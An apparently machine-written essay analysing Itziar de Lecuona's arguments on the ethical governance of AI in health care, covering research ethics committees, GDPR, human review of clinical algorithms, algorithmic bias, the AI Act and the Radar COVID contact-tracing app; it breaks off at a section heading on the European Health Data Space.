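# Itziar de Lecuona on the ethical governance of artificial intelligence in health care

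## Who is Itziar de Lecuona, and from what principles does she argue?

Itziar de Lecuona (Barcelona, 1976) is a jurist and bioethicist at the University of Barcelona. She studies what happens to patients' rights when hospitals, researchers and companies apply artificial intelligence (AI) to large collections of health data. Her work in bioethics, the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise, overlaps with law and addresses who may use a patient's data, for what purpose, and who checks the plan beforehand. Since 2021 she has directed the university's Bioethics and Law Observatory, a research centre, and since February 2026 she has held its UNESCO Chair in Bioethics.

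### Career and posts

De Lecuona has a doctorate in law and a master's degree in bioethics and law, both from Barcelona, and began her academic career there in 2001, according to the Bioethics and Law Observatory. But her post is in the Department of Medicine, and she is also academic secretary of the Faculty of Medicine and Health Sciences.

From 2012 to 2020 she sat on the research ethics committee of the Hospital Clínic, a large teaching hospital in Barcelona. The Bioethics and Law Observatory's *Itziar de Lecuona*, a curriculum vitae, also lists her service on the Bioethics Committee of Catalonia (2015–2020) and the science ministry's multidisciplinary working group on COVID-19 (2020–2022). In June 2020 she spoke about the bioethics of the pandemic before a commission of the Spanish Congress. According to the University of Barcelona's *CV* for her, in April 2021 she appeared as an expert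 in a Senate study on regulating disruptive technologies. She leads the ethics work in two European biomedical projects on cirrhosis, MICROB-PREDICT and DECISION, so she works within the research system whose safeguards she wants to strengthen.

María Casado, a professor of philosophy of law, founded the Observatory in 1995 and directed it until 2021, with de Lecuona as deputy from 2014. The centre brings together lawyers, philosophers, physicians and biologists. Its Opinion Group publishes reports for legislators and the public. According to the Observatory, Spain's laws on assisted reproduction (2006) and biomedical research (2007) incorporated its earlier recommendations.

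UNESCO renewed the chair on 3 February 2026 and appointed de Lecuona to succeed Casado, who had held it since 2007. In May 2026 the Bioethics and Law Observatory's *Our team* page listed her as director, chairholder, academic secretary of the medical faculty, co-director of the master's programme and director of the centre's journal, *Revista de Bioética y Derecho*.

She is also principal investigator of BIOEVAINNOLAW, a project on unresolved bioethical questions in the review of health research that relies on AI, genetic technologies and personal data. Spain's Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities funds it, with European Union money. In June 2024 the project held a seminar on organoids, small structures grown from human cells to imitate an organ. Participants discussed, among other things, samples that cannot be fully anonymised, for instance because the donor has a rare disease.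 The Bioethics and Law Observatory again named the project, with de Lecuona as its head, in its notice of a lecture on solidarity and AI scheduled for 7 October 2026.

### Her main texts on data and AI

- De Lecuona (2018), in *Evaluación de los aspectos metodológicos, éticos, legales y sociales de proyectos*, explains in three pages how ethics committees should review health research with big data.
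- De Lecuona (2020), in *Aspectos éticos, legales y sociales del uso de la inteligencia artificial*, gives the fullest statement of her views, with the COVID-19 pandemic as its setting.
- De Lecuona (2020), in *Pautes per avaluar projectes de recerca i innovació en salut*, turns the same analysis into guidelines in Catalan, Spanish and English for committees, research centres and legislators.
- De Lecuona (2021), in *Review of biomedical research and innovation that uses emergent technologies*, takes up the challenges that ethics committees face in a data-driven society.
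- The University of Barcelona's *Itziar de Lecuona*, an interview from 2021 on her appointment as director, covers biased algorithms, the pandemic and the aims of the Observatory.
- *Bioethics and polygenic risk scoring of human embryos* (2024), which she wrote with the geneticist Gemma Marfany for the Observatory, concerns clinics that rank embryos by their estimated genetic risk of disease. It deals with prediction from genetic data more than with AI.
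- A call for papers from October 2024 announces a journal issue on ethics committees in universities, which she coordinates with José Luis Molina of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Its topics include generative AI in research.
- The Observatory's notice of her UNESCO appointment (February 2026) summarises her current lines of work: ethics committees and personal data, the trade in the human body and its data, and the convergence of AI with other technologies.

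Most of the listed work dates from 2018 to 2021, so her longest argument about AI in health predates ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act. The later entries show which questions concern her, but they don't restate the argument at similar length.

Most of these texts are in Spanish or Catalan, which suits an ambition she expressed in the interview. She placed the Observatory in the "Ibero-American scenario", meaning Spain, Portugal and Latin America, and said that it had broken its dependence on the "Anglo-Saxon" discourse that usually dominates. The institutional ties are clear, since the chair runs exchanges with Latin American universities and the Observatory's board includes an Ecuadorian neurologist and a lawyer who trained in Peru. The intellectual break is less complete. The 2020 article draws its diagnosis of the digital economy from books that Shoshana Zuboff, Frank Pasquale, Cathy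 O'Neil, Evgeny Morozov and Carissa Véliz wrote in English, though its legal framework comes from the Council of Europe, the European Union and Spain.

### The committee and the regulation

Two institutions recur throughout her work. A research ethics committee is an independent, interdisciplinary body whose approval a health research project needs before it starts. Researchers submit their plan, and the committee asks whether the science is sound, whether the project has social value, and whether the expected benefits justify the risks to participants. In Spain the health departments of the regional governments accredit these committees. Legislators first had trials of medicines and medical devices in mind, and the committees' remit later spread to studies in which nobody swallows a pill or undergoes a procedure. A study of stored records still carries a risk, since confidential information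 may leak. De Lecuona counts freedom of research among the rights that a committee protects, so its task includes letting good projects through. (She also thinks that the committees are badly equipped for AI.)

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, covers any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a phone's location, an internet address or a hospital file. It gives stronger protection to special categories of data, including health, genetic and biometric data. Anyone who processes personal data must do so lawfully and openly, state a specific purpose, use only the data needed for that purpose, keep it accurate and secure, and store it no longer than necessary. People have the right to see, correct, erase and move their data, and the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision.

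Hospitals collect data to treat patients, and researchers later want to use them for other purposes, which lawyers call secondary use. European legislators settled part of this conflict between privacy and research before any committee met, because Article 5 of the GDPR treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. De Lecuona reproduces this rule in a footnote in the guidelines. Reusing medical records for research thus does not breach the limit on purposes merely because the records were collected for treatment, though researchers must still comply with the rest of the regulation.

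### Human rights as common ground

De Lecuona argues from a secular bioethics based on internationally recognised human rights. In the University of Barcelona interview, she described the Observatory's approach in those terms and added that its purpose is an informed public debate in which people can make free decisions. She begins with instruments that states have adopted, such as UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005), and asks whether a practice complies with them. Another bioethicist might begin with a theory of welfare or a religious account of the person. People of different moral outlooks can follow her kind of argument, but her texts contain little to persuade a reader who doubts the order of values in the instruments.

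It also makes her cautious about demands for new law. In the 2020 article de Lecuona called it a common error to suppose that emerging technologies (her collective term for technologies including AI, big data analysis, biometrics and health apps) lack rules, since the GDPR applies to all of them. She complained instead of a "certain paralysis" in applying the rules. The 2024 call for papers similarly emphasizes that research now operates under an unprecedented amount of ethical and legal regulation, while old problems in ethical review persist. She does want legislators to fill particular gaps, including the powers and accreditation of the committees.

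### The individual first, and the harm of doing nothing

The rule she repeats most often is that the interests of science, technology and society must not prevail over those of the individual. She takes it from article 2 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, which Spain ratified in 1999. The article is narrower than her rule, giving the interests and welfare of the human being precedence over the "sole interest" of society or science. De Lecuona quotes it correctly in a note, but in her own sentences she omits "sole" and adds technology. A study that serves both society and the patients whose data it uses does not obviously fall under the treaty's rule, because society's interest is not the only one at stake. Under her version, the individual seems to prevail in any conflict with the project.

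In the same opening pages, however, she writes that it would be "maleficente" to leave these technologies and personal data unused when they could benefit people and society, especially in a pandemic. In medical ethics, maleficence means doing harm, and many writers would consider a failure to help less serious. By using the word, de Lecuona denies that refusing to use data is a safe default, so in her view an ethics committee that turns down a useful project must justify its decision.

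These two commitments conflict. Suppose a hospital wants to build a system that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. The system needs thousands of old medical records, along with scans and entries from other databases. If the individual comes first, a patient's wish to keep their file out of the project can't be outweighed by any number of future patients. But if leaving data unused is a harm, those future patients also have a claim, and some of them may die without the prediction.

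She replies in part that the two groups overlap, since most of the people whose data feed such systems will also receive the results. She adds that Spanish research rests on solidarity: people give samples and data to benefit others, and may decline without penalty. Both points reduce the conflict but do not remove it. She accepts that participants often gain nothing directly, and solidarity does not resolve the conflict for patients who decline.

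She says the remaining cases should be weighed project by project. The guidelines allow restrictions of people's rights for reasons of public health and collective interest, if they are proportionate and justified, "but never annulled". They also forbid any relaxation of protection, least of all in a pandemic. The two rules are consistent if the standard of protection is the test of justification and proportionality. On that reading, a health authority may limit a right when it can show that the limit passes the test, and an emergency can change which limits pass, but the test still applies.

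On this reading, the priority of the individual is weaker than her slogan suggests. It means that no public benefit can abolish a right altogether, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the data. This position is defensible, and it is closer to the text of article 2 than to her paraphrase.

The weighing itself consists largely of practical questions. A committee should ask which data the researchers want and how they will obtain and store them, who will have access and for how long, and what happens to the data after the project ends. In 2018 de Lecuona had already written that transparency mattered more than an "obsession" with informed consent at every moment, and that committees should protect privacy without limiting freedom of research unjustifiably. So an individual's refusal or silence does not decide every case, and much depends on the judgment of the people who sit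 on the committee. What she does not supply is a scale. The 2020 article contains no worked example in which a large medical benefit meets a moderate loss of privacy and the reader learns which one gives way. (One thing she keeps out of the balance altogether is profit from personal data, which she would simply prohibit.)

### Safety or privacy

De Lecuona says the pandemic presented a false dichotomy between staying safe and keeping one's data private. Her best evidence comes from the guidelines, which describe health data sitting in unconnected databases without proper pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers so that only someone with separately kept information can link the data to a person), and a shortage of public infrastructure in Europe to manage them. These defects expose patients and slow down research, so repairing them would help both. She took a similar line on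 contact-tracing apps. She was willing to regard them as public infrastructure for the common good, but she objected to the secrecy around the design and testing of Radar COVID, the app that the Spanish government recommended.

The argument is weaker when applied to the amount of data. She says that big data analysis reverses the old order of research, since organisations first accumulate data and then decide what to ask of them. She writes that the GDPR principles of proportionality and data minimisation "do not fit" the digital world, but concludes that AI projects must respect them anyway. If she is right on both counts, some analyses that might have helped patients will not take place. Better databases cannot prevent that loss, which counts as a harm on her own premise about unused data.

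## What may an algorithm decide in clinical care?

De Lecuona holds that an algorithm may advise, and that people must review and correct its output. Suppose the hospital that wanted to predict which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate now has a working system, and it gives a woman on the ward a low risk score. On de Lecuona's view, a doctor decides whether she goes to intensive care, using the score as one piece of evidence.

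### Advice under human review

De Lecuona stated the rule most plainly in the 2021 University of Barcelona interview, where she said that the algorithm supports decisions and that humans have to review and correct any decision based on AI. In her 2020 article, she had applied a similar rule to deep learning, a technique in which a system finds its own patterns in large numbers of examples. She noted that such systems can come to make decisions by themselves. She wanted people to check them during development and again before use, and in the interview she extended this check to everyday use.

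De Lecuona is ambiguous about what humans should review. She says in the interview that they should review decisions, and a few sentences later that they should constantly review the algorithm. Reviewing decisions means that a doctor looks at each patient's score before anyone acts on it, while reviewing the algorithm means that somebody examines its results across hundreds or thousands of patients and corrects the system where it goes wrong. A hospital could do either without the other, and the costs differ enormously. She probably wants both, but she doesn't say what should happen when a hospital can afford only one.

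Her rule also implies that a person is responsible for the outcome, but it is less clear which person. The 2020 article says "responsibility for the algorithm" is still unsettled, and it lists the responsibility of everyone involved in health innovation among the questions that urgently need study. If the woman with the low score dies, the article offers no way to divide the blame between the doctor who trusted the score and the company that sold the system.

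The view of AI as a support tool is common in Spanish medicine. The Organización Médica Colegial, the national body of the medical colleges, adopted "intelligent medicine, human decisions" as the non-negotiable principle of its *Manual de Buenas Prácticas para la Inteligencia Artificial en Medicina*. Under MurciaSalud's guidance for health professionals, *Orientaciones para profesionales sanitarios en el uso de la IA*, staff may not delegate clinical decisions to AI without supervision and should tell patients when it influences a diagnosis or treatment. In November 2026, Catalonia's health minister, Olga Pané, said that AI will take care of the disease and doctors will take care of the patients, according to Redacción Médica's *Pané* (2026). Taken literally, this would give diagnosis to AI, whereas de Lecuona leaves it with the doctor. But Pané made the remark at a public forum, and it is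 not a policy. She also asked for limits on the risks.

### What the patient can demand

Most of the detailed guarantees in the 2020 article come from the Council of Europe. De Lecuona summarises two sets of guidelines by the committee that oversees the Council's data protection treaty, one on big data (2017) and one on AI (2019). She recommends them as a complement to the GDPR in health care, so she evidently agrees with them.

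The 2017 guidelines are mostly about how organisations handle data, with rules on risk assessment, consent and re-identification, but they also cover decisions based on big data analysis. Whoever makes such a decision is free to disregard the system's recommendation. Anyone affected by the decision can ask for the reasoning behind it and contest it before a competent authority. If there are signs of discrimination, the organisation that processed the data must show that none occurred. This last rule could matter a good deal to patients, who see only their own files and so cannot prove a pattern of discrimination.

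In the 2019 guidelines the committee turned to developers and governments. People should know when they are dealing with an AI application, and they should receive an account of its reasoning and of the consequences. Developers should leave them free to decline it, which means that an alternative has to exist. They should also design their products so that nobody faces a significant automated decision without a chance to put their own view. The committee warned governments against relying too heavily on AI and told them to preserve human intervention. (It wanted duties of transparency in public contracts as well.)

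European law already contains a binding version of the right concerning automated decisions, in article 22 of the GDPR. The article covers only decisions "based solely on" automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a hospital might avoid it by having a doctor sign each result. As an exception, a decision that uses health data may be fully automated if the patient explicitly consents or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. A patient who has consented can still ask for a human to step in.

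In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital ward where doctors nearly always follow the computer, but the case concerned loans, and no one can be sure how the judges would treat a clinical score.

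### Prejudice in the data

De Lecuona briefly explains that data carry human prejudice because they come from the world as it is, and that a system that learns from them will repeat that prejudice. The result is algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of a group because of an algorithm's data or design. Her remedy, which she partly credits to AI experts, is to examine and clean the data before the system is used, and then to keep reviewing the algorithm.

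Her main example is Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment. In the 2020 article she writes that Jeff Bezos announced that the company would not offer the tool, because it never put a woman first even when she had the best CV. She cites Reuters, whose original report, Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (October 2018), is less dramatic. Dastin reported no announcement by Bezos. People familiar with the project told him that the system had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and that it marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers neutralised those terms but could not guarantee that the system would find no other way to discriminate, and Amazon later disbanded the team.

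The bias was real, but her claim that the tool never chose a woman goes beyond the report. The example also concerns hiring, where a wrong answer means somebody misses a job interview. The mechanism she describes has appeared in medicine too. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, a 2024 review, mentions software for detecting skin cancer that worked poorly on dark skin because its developers had trained it on light-skinned people.

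The same review mentions an algorithm that fits her account less well, which many US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues measured its bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) by comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

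The problem arose because the developers had the algorithm predict the future cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. The developers had left race out of the algorithm, and the researchers did not trace the problem to faulty records. Cleaning the data would not have helped, because the scores would be unfair even if every cost figure were correct.

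De Lecuona's other remedy, constant review of the algorithm, works better here, provided the review is statistical. A conscientious doctor who checked one score at a time would have had little chance of noticing the unfairness, which appears only when someone compares thousands of patients.

Checking an algorithm for bias also requires sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the disparity only because they knew each patient's race. De Lecuona wants AI projects to process as few personal data as possible, but a hospital that followed this advice strictly might delete the data it needed to check for bias. The European Union's AI Act resolves this conflict partly in favour of the bias check. It lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, when other data won't do.

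### A good result that nobody can explain

Bias is one reason to want to know how an AI system reaches its outputs. Some systems are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how an input leads to an output. De Lecuona asks in the 2020 article how anyone can justify a final decision if part of the process has no explanation, even if the decision brings more benefit than risk.

De Lecuona leaves the question open. She says that zero risk does not exist and that society has to determine how much risk it will accept, but she doesn't say where the threshold should lie. Her view of risk suggests that she would not ban black boxes outright.

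The case for using black-box algorithms is stronger in medicine than it might be elsewhere. Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long relied on treatments without knowing how they work. They gave aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a full explanation of its effect. Evidence that patients do better justifies the prescription. On this view, a hospital should ask for a good trial of the COVID-19 predictor and worry less about its inner workings.

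There are two difficulties with this. The first is that a trial reports how a system performs on average, or in the groups that the researchers thought to compare, and the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how much an average can hide. The second concerns the right to contest. The woman on the ward may ask why the doctor kept her out of intensive care. If the doctor examined her and reached the same conclusion as the system, the doctor can give her a reason. But if the doctor thought she looked ill and deferred to the score, the doctor can honestly say only that the system is usually right. That might be a good reason to follow the system, but it gives her almost nothing to dispute and is hard to reconcile with the account of reasoning in the Council of Europe's guidelines.

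### How good are people at catching the machine's mistakes?

De Lecuona's rule rests on the assumption that a human reviewer will notice when the system is wrong. Recent studies give some reason to doubt this.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Every doctor could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial was small and used only written cases, but the bad advice lowered the doctors' scores despite their training and their freedom to ignore it.

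Doctors who use AI may also gradually lose skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during an examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. This was an observational study, and the centres were also performing many more colonoscopies by then, so fatigue or a different mix of patients could account for some of the drop. If the effect is real, it is a problem for any scheme of human review, because using the system weakens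 the skill that the reviewer needs.

There is also good evidence that AI can help clinicians. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced reading work by 44%. Radiologists still made the decisions, so this use of AI is close to what de Lecuona means by support.

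The difference is probably in how the work was organised. The Swedish trial's designers decided in advance which images a second person should read, while the doctors in Pakistan had only a general freedom to disagree. A rule requiring human review of the output is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what the reviewer will look at, how long they will have and what they will do when they disagree.

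De Lecuona's later work suggests that she sees some of this. In a 2023 chapter on respect for autonomy in machine learning, published in the Catalan conference proceedings *Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, she, Paula Subías-Beltrán, Oriol Pujol and Vicent Ribas Ripoll argue that autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions, remains a theoretical concept that translates badly into practice, and that disparities persist as a result. This is more pessimistic than anything in the interview two years earlier.

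Subías Beltrán (2025) develops the theme at book length in *Algorithmic Governance in Digital Health*, which assesses autonomy at four stages: when developers capture the world as data, when they choose how to represent it, when they build the model, and when the model makes a prediction. A doctor who checks a score becomes involved at the last stage. By then, other people have decided what the system classifies as illness and whose records it learned from, without input from the doctor or the patient.

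De Lecuona returned to health care in 2025 with a two-page editorial, *Ethical challenges of AI-based innovation in the Spanish National Health System*, and an article on neurotechnology, which covers devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. In *AI and neurotechnology* (online October 2025, in print 2026), she and René Fernando Estévez Abad warn that such devices process very sensitive data and can affect behaviour as well as health. They conclude that good care requires rethinking the relationship between humans and technology. The freedom to refuse or contest a system protects patients less if the system can influence their choices, a problem that the 2020 rule did not have to face.

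### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Hospitals that use the systems must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

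For the most part, the Act requires that a person be able to intervene, without requiring a doctor to approve every output. Of de Lecuona's two kinds of review, this is closer to review of the system, although a hospital may choose to require both.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside certification. The second group includes most diagnostic software, which European law treats as a medical device. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for the listed uses, so a patient in emergency triage will have that right while one whose scan is analysed by certified diagnostic software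 may not. Until the duties apply, hospitals have to work with the GDPR, medical device law and professional guidance.

### A prescription without a doctor's visit

The support-tool view is easy to apply when a doctor checks the system's output before it reaches the patient. A company in Utah is gradually reducing that review. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that an AI from Nolla Health had begun to issue new acne prescriptions with the state's approval. The system can choose only among a few topical treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review prescriptions after they are issued, and after that they check a weekly sample.

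The pilot meets de Lecuona's rules of 2020 and 2021 for the first 100 patients, because a physician reviews each decision and can correct it in time. After that, the AI decides and the physician finds out later. If her rule applies to each decision, the pilot breaks it from the 101st patient on, but if it applies to the algorithm as a whole, even the weekly sample might be enough.

The rarer the errors are, the less reassurance the early stages give. Suppose one prescription in 200 is wrong and physicians recognise every wrong one they see. There is still about a 60% chance that the first 100 patients include no error, and about an 8% chance that the first 500 include none. So the physicians will probably catch a fault this common before they move to sampling, but they could easily miss one that affects one patient in 2,000.

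Having a physician review the algorithm's choice a week later may be acceptable for acne. The short list of treatments limits the damage a wrong choice can do, and by de Lecuona's own premise, withholding a useful technology from people who would otherwise wait for an appointment is also a harm. The same schedule would be very hard to defend for the COVID-19 predictor, because a patient with a low score might die before the physician reviewed it.

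## Why does she want to limit technology companies' access to health data?

Much clinical AI is commercial, and the companies that build it need patients' records. De Lecuona distrusts this arrangement because technology companies make money from data that patients give to help others. She calls the danger the commodification of personal data, which means treating the data as goods to sell or exchange for profit.

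### How research could become a data market

De Lecuona starts from the point that people give samples and data for research out of solidarity. Taxpayers also fund much of the work, so in her view the results should serve the public.

The appeal to solidarity fits a biobank, which stores human tissue and other samples for research, better than a hospital archive. Donors choose to give tissue to a biobank, whereas patients tell a doctor about their symptoms to get treatment, and researchers can sometimes reuse the record without asking them again. The argument from taxes applies to both biobanks and hospital archives.

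She then argues that the large technology companies make their money by exploiting personal data. She names Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, and says their interest in a dataset differs from a doctor's. Her description fits advertising, which earns Google and Facebook most of their money. It fits cloud computing less well, because the customer pays for storage and processing, and the contract can forbid the provider from using the data.

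Her best example from health involves none of the five. In 2018 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline made a $300 million deal with 23andMe, which sells genetic tests directly to consumers. People had bought a test to learn about their ancestry or their risk of disease, and their data became raw material for drug research. (When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, the database was among the assets for sale.)

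Hospitals and governments can't easily avoid the big companies, which own most of the software and clouds that biomedicine uses. De Lecuona finds it alarming that public health systems have no clouds of their own. In an interview as the new director of the Bioethics and Law Observatory, she blamed this dependence on mainly US firms on the shortage of European infrastructure. Drawing on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, she also argues that taxpayers financed the internet and GPS, on which these firms built their businesses, so governments should make sure the resulting value serves the common good.

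She therefore concludes that a project can look like research but function as a data market. She mentions hackathons, in which outside programmers compete for a prize to develop an algorithm, and pandemic apps that collected many personal details through questionnaires about symptoms or emotional support. Developers also seek ethical approval from well-known hospitals, whose reputation serves as a seal of quality for their algorithms. In biobanks, companies have asked for exclusive access to samples and offered publications in prestigious journals in return. Researchers have reason to accept because they need publications and funding.

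De Lecuona shows that there are incentives to create data markets, but she does not document a Spanish AI project that was really one, and she often writes of "possible" markets. In the interview, she allowed that people might help create them out of ignorance or because rules were missing. Her evidence supports that claim better than the stronger claim that people are disguising these markets.

### What would a ban on profit forbid?

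De Lecuona wants states to prohibit profit from personal data. She treats the trade in human tissue and the trade in data as one trend, so the obvious model for this ban is Article 21 of the Oviedo Convention, which forbids financial gain from the body and its parts. Under that rule nobody may sell a kidney, but hospitals can still pay surgeons and buy instruments from companies.

A similarly narrow ban on profit from data would stop a hospital from selling records and a company from reselling them. A broad ban would also stop a company from profiting from any product it developed with the records. The broad ban would rule out most new medicines and nearly all commercial diagnostic software, because developers need patients' data to test these products.

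She doesn't say whether she means a narrow ban on selling data or a wider one. Her objection to profit through the "monetisation" of data suggests the narrow ban, as does her wish for the results to return to people as treatments, which companies usually make. But the narrow ban would not address much of what worries her. A company could still receive records free of charge for an approved study, develop an algorithm and sell it to the hospital that supplied the records, because no data would have been sold.

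Public infrastructure would close part of this gap. If health systems had their own clouds, researchers could combine data there under public control, and hospitals could set the terms for working with companies. De Lecuona asks that the data be reliable, traceable and readable by different systems. She gives no estimate of the cost, a serious omission in a proposal to replace some of the richest companies in the world.

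### May a patient refuse?

She also wants society to treat privacy as both a common good and a fundamental right, because the trade in data affects people who never agreed to it. Genetic data, for example, reveal information about relatives and descendants. She cites Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that exploited the data of about 50 million people during the 2016 US election campaign. She says it helped Donald Trump win. Nobody has established this, but the example does show that misuse of data can become a problem for a democracy as well as for the people in the database.

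It follows that a state may forbid people to sell their data even when they are willing. The right and the common good support each other here, but they may conflict when someone refuses a use of their data that would benefit everyone.

A woman with a rare cancer might ask her hospital to leave her file out of a national study of treatments. If privacy is the common good, her refusal protects something everyone has reason to value. But de Lecuona writes in her conclusions that data should also count as a common good. In that case, the woman is withholding something from other patients, and because the disease is rare, a few refusals could ruin the study.

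The two ideas are compatible if the common good is privacy. Patients may then give away their data or keep it, but may not sell it, which is roughly how Spain treats blood and kidneys. If the common good is the data, de Lecuona needs a rule for overriding a patient's refusal to share it. The proportionality test in her guidelines is the closest she comes to offering one.

### Radar COVID

De Lecuona's main example is Radar COVID, the Spanish contact-tracing app of 2020. Phones with the app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. A user who tested positive received a 12-digit code from the health service and could then upload the phone's recent keys to a server. Other phones downloaded the keys and checked whether their owners had spent more than 15 minutes within two metres of that person.

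*Recurso de reposición Nº RR/00189/2022*, a document from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes the app's history. In June 2020 the government hired Indra, a Spanish technology company, under an emergency procedure for €330,537.52. A pilot with simulated infections ran on La Gomera from 29 June to 31 July, and the app went into service nationally on 19 August. Indra ran the system on Amazon's cloud, and the app relied on software from Apple and Google. The Spanish state's app therefore depended on three of the five companies that de Lecuona names.

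She called the app a clear example of opacity, and made several specific complaints.

She wrote that the government had not released the app's code. This was no longer true when she submitted her article in October 2020, because the government had announced the release on 9 September. She cites a manifesto on transparency in public software from that September, so she may have repeated a complaint that had been true a few weeks earlier. Still, the release came three weeks after the national launch, when users had already downloaded the app more than 3.7 million times.

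She wrote that nobody had carried out the required assessments of the risks to personal data. The GDPR requires such an assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The government did draw one up, but only on 12 August, after the pilot had ended with over 58,000 downloads. In it, the government conceded that users might be identifiable. Five days earlier, the app's privacy policy had stated that the app stored no personal data and that rights such as access and erasure therefore did not apply. The AEPD found that the first version of the assessment examined only compliance with the state's security standard, not the risks to data protection, so her complaint was sound even though her statement was literally false.

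She relied on an *El País* report of 22 October 2020 that the app had had a security flaw since its launch. According to the developers' security notice, only people who had tested positive sent keys to the server. Anyone able to watch the traffic, such as a phone company, could therefore tell that a user was infected without reading the message. To remedy this, the developers made other phones send dummy messages.

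De Lecuona reports that citizens and expert advisers asked for the contract file, including the part on the pilot, and that the government refused because publication might harm Indra's commercial interests. The contract weakens this excuse, since it gave the state exclusive ownership of everything Indra produced. The government could have blacked out any details of the company's prices or methods that deserved protection and published the rest.

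On 18 February 2022 the AEPD reprimanded the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, the government department behind the app. It found breaches of the GDPR's rules on transparency, accountability, information for users, data protection by design and impact assessments. It also found that the division of roles between public bodies broke the regulation. The two ministries involved did not publish their agreement on the app in the official gazette, BOE (2020), until 15 October 2020, eight weeks after the national launch. Spanish law does not let the authority fine public bodies of this kind, so a reprimand was the available sanction. The secretariat appealed.

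The decision came more than a year after de Lecuona wrote, and it supports her argument about transparency. It gives little support to her argument about data markets, because none of the breaches concerned the sale of data and the body at fault was public. Radar COVID was the kind of public infrastructure she wants more of, but public ownership did not make it transparent.

### What she asks of public bodies

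Her complaints about the app amount to a set of duties. Before launch, a public body should hold an informed debate about the design and assess the risks. It should also publish the code and open the contract file, including the results of any pilot. (The report on the La Gomera pilot is dated 28 January 2021, almost six months after the pilot ended.)

The Council of Europe's guidelines, which she cites with approval, call on governments to use public contracts to require suppliers to be transparent, assess the effects on people's rights beforehand and watch for harm afterwards. The authorities should have enough staff and money to check that suppliers comply. The guidelines on big data also call for the results of risk assessments to be published, subject to legal safeguards.

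This is the most practical part of her position, because a hospital can write such terms into a contract without waiting for a new law. It has to do so before signing, because the company has much less reason to agree afterwards. Openness after the launch also helps experts find faults only once users have been exposed to the risk.

### The case for letting companies in

Radar COVID also shows why governments turn to companies. The pilot began two weeks after the government hired Indra. Apple and Google control the operating systems of nearly all phones, so a public body would have struggled to build a reliable Bluetooth app without them. Their software also helped protect privacy, because each phone checked for contacts itself and no central server held a list of who had met whom.

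The government reported that in the pilot the app detected an average of 6.4 close contacts per simulated case, while human tracers in the Canary Islands were finding 3.5. The comparison is unfair because the tracers were dealing with real patients, but it was reasonable to want to try the app.

The government depended on a commercial cloud partly because using one was faster. Under the contract, Indra was to use, as far as possible, components that would allow a later move to the state's own cloud. If the government had refused on principle to use a commercial cloud, it would have had to wait for a public one, and by de Lecuona's own standard that delay could have been a harm.

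A broad ban on profit would have greater drawbacks. Turning a promising algorithm into something a hospital can use takes trials, certification and maintenance, and companies pay for these because they expect to earn the money back. The state could pay instead, but only if it was willing to fund the many products that fail.

De Lecuona could reply that dependence on large companies grows with every contract, because each one makes a public alternative less likely. I think that is right, but it is an argument for funding public infrastructure, which a state could do without banning profit.

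### What the European Health Data Space permits

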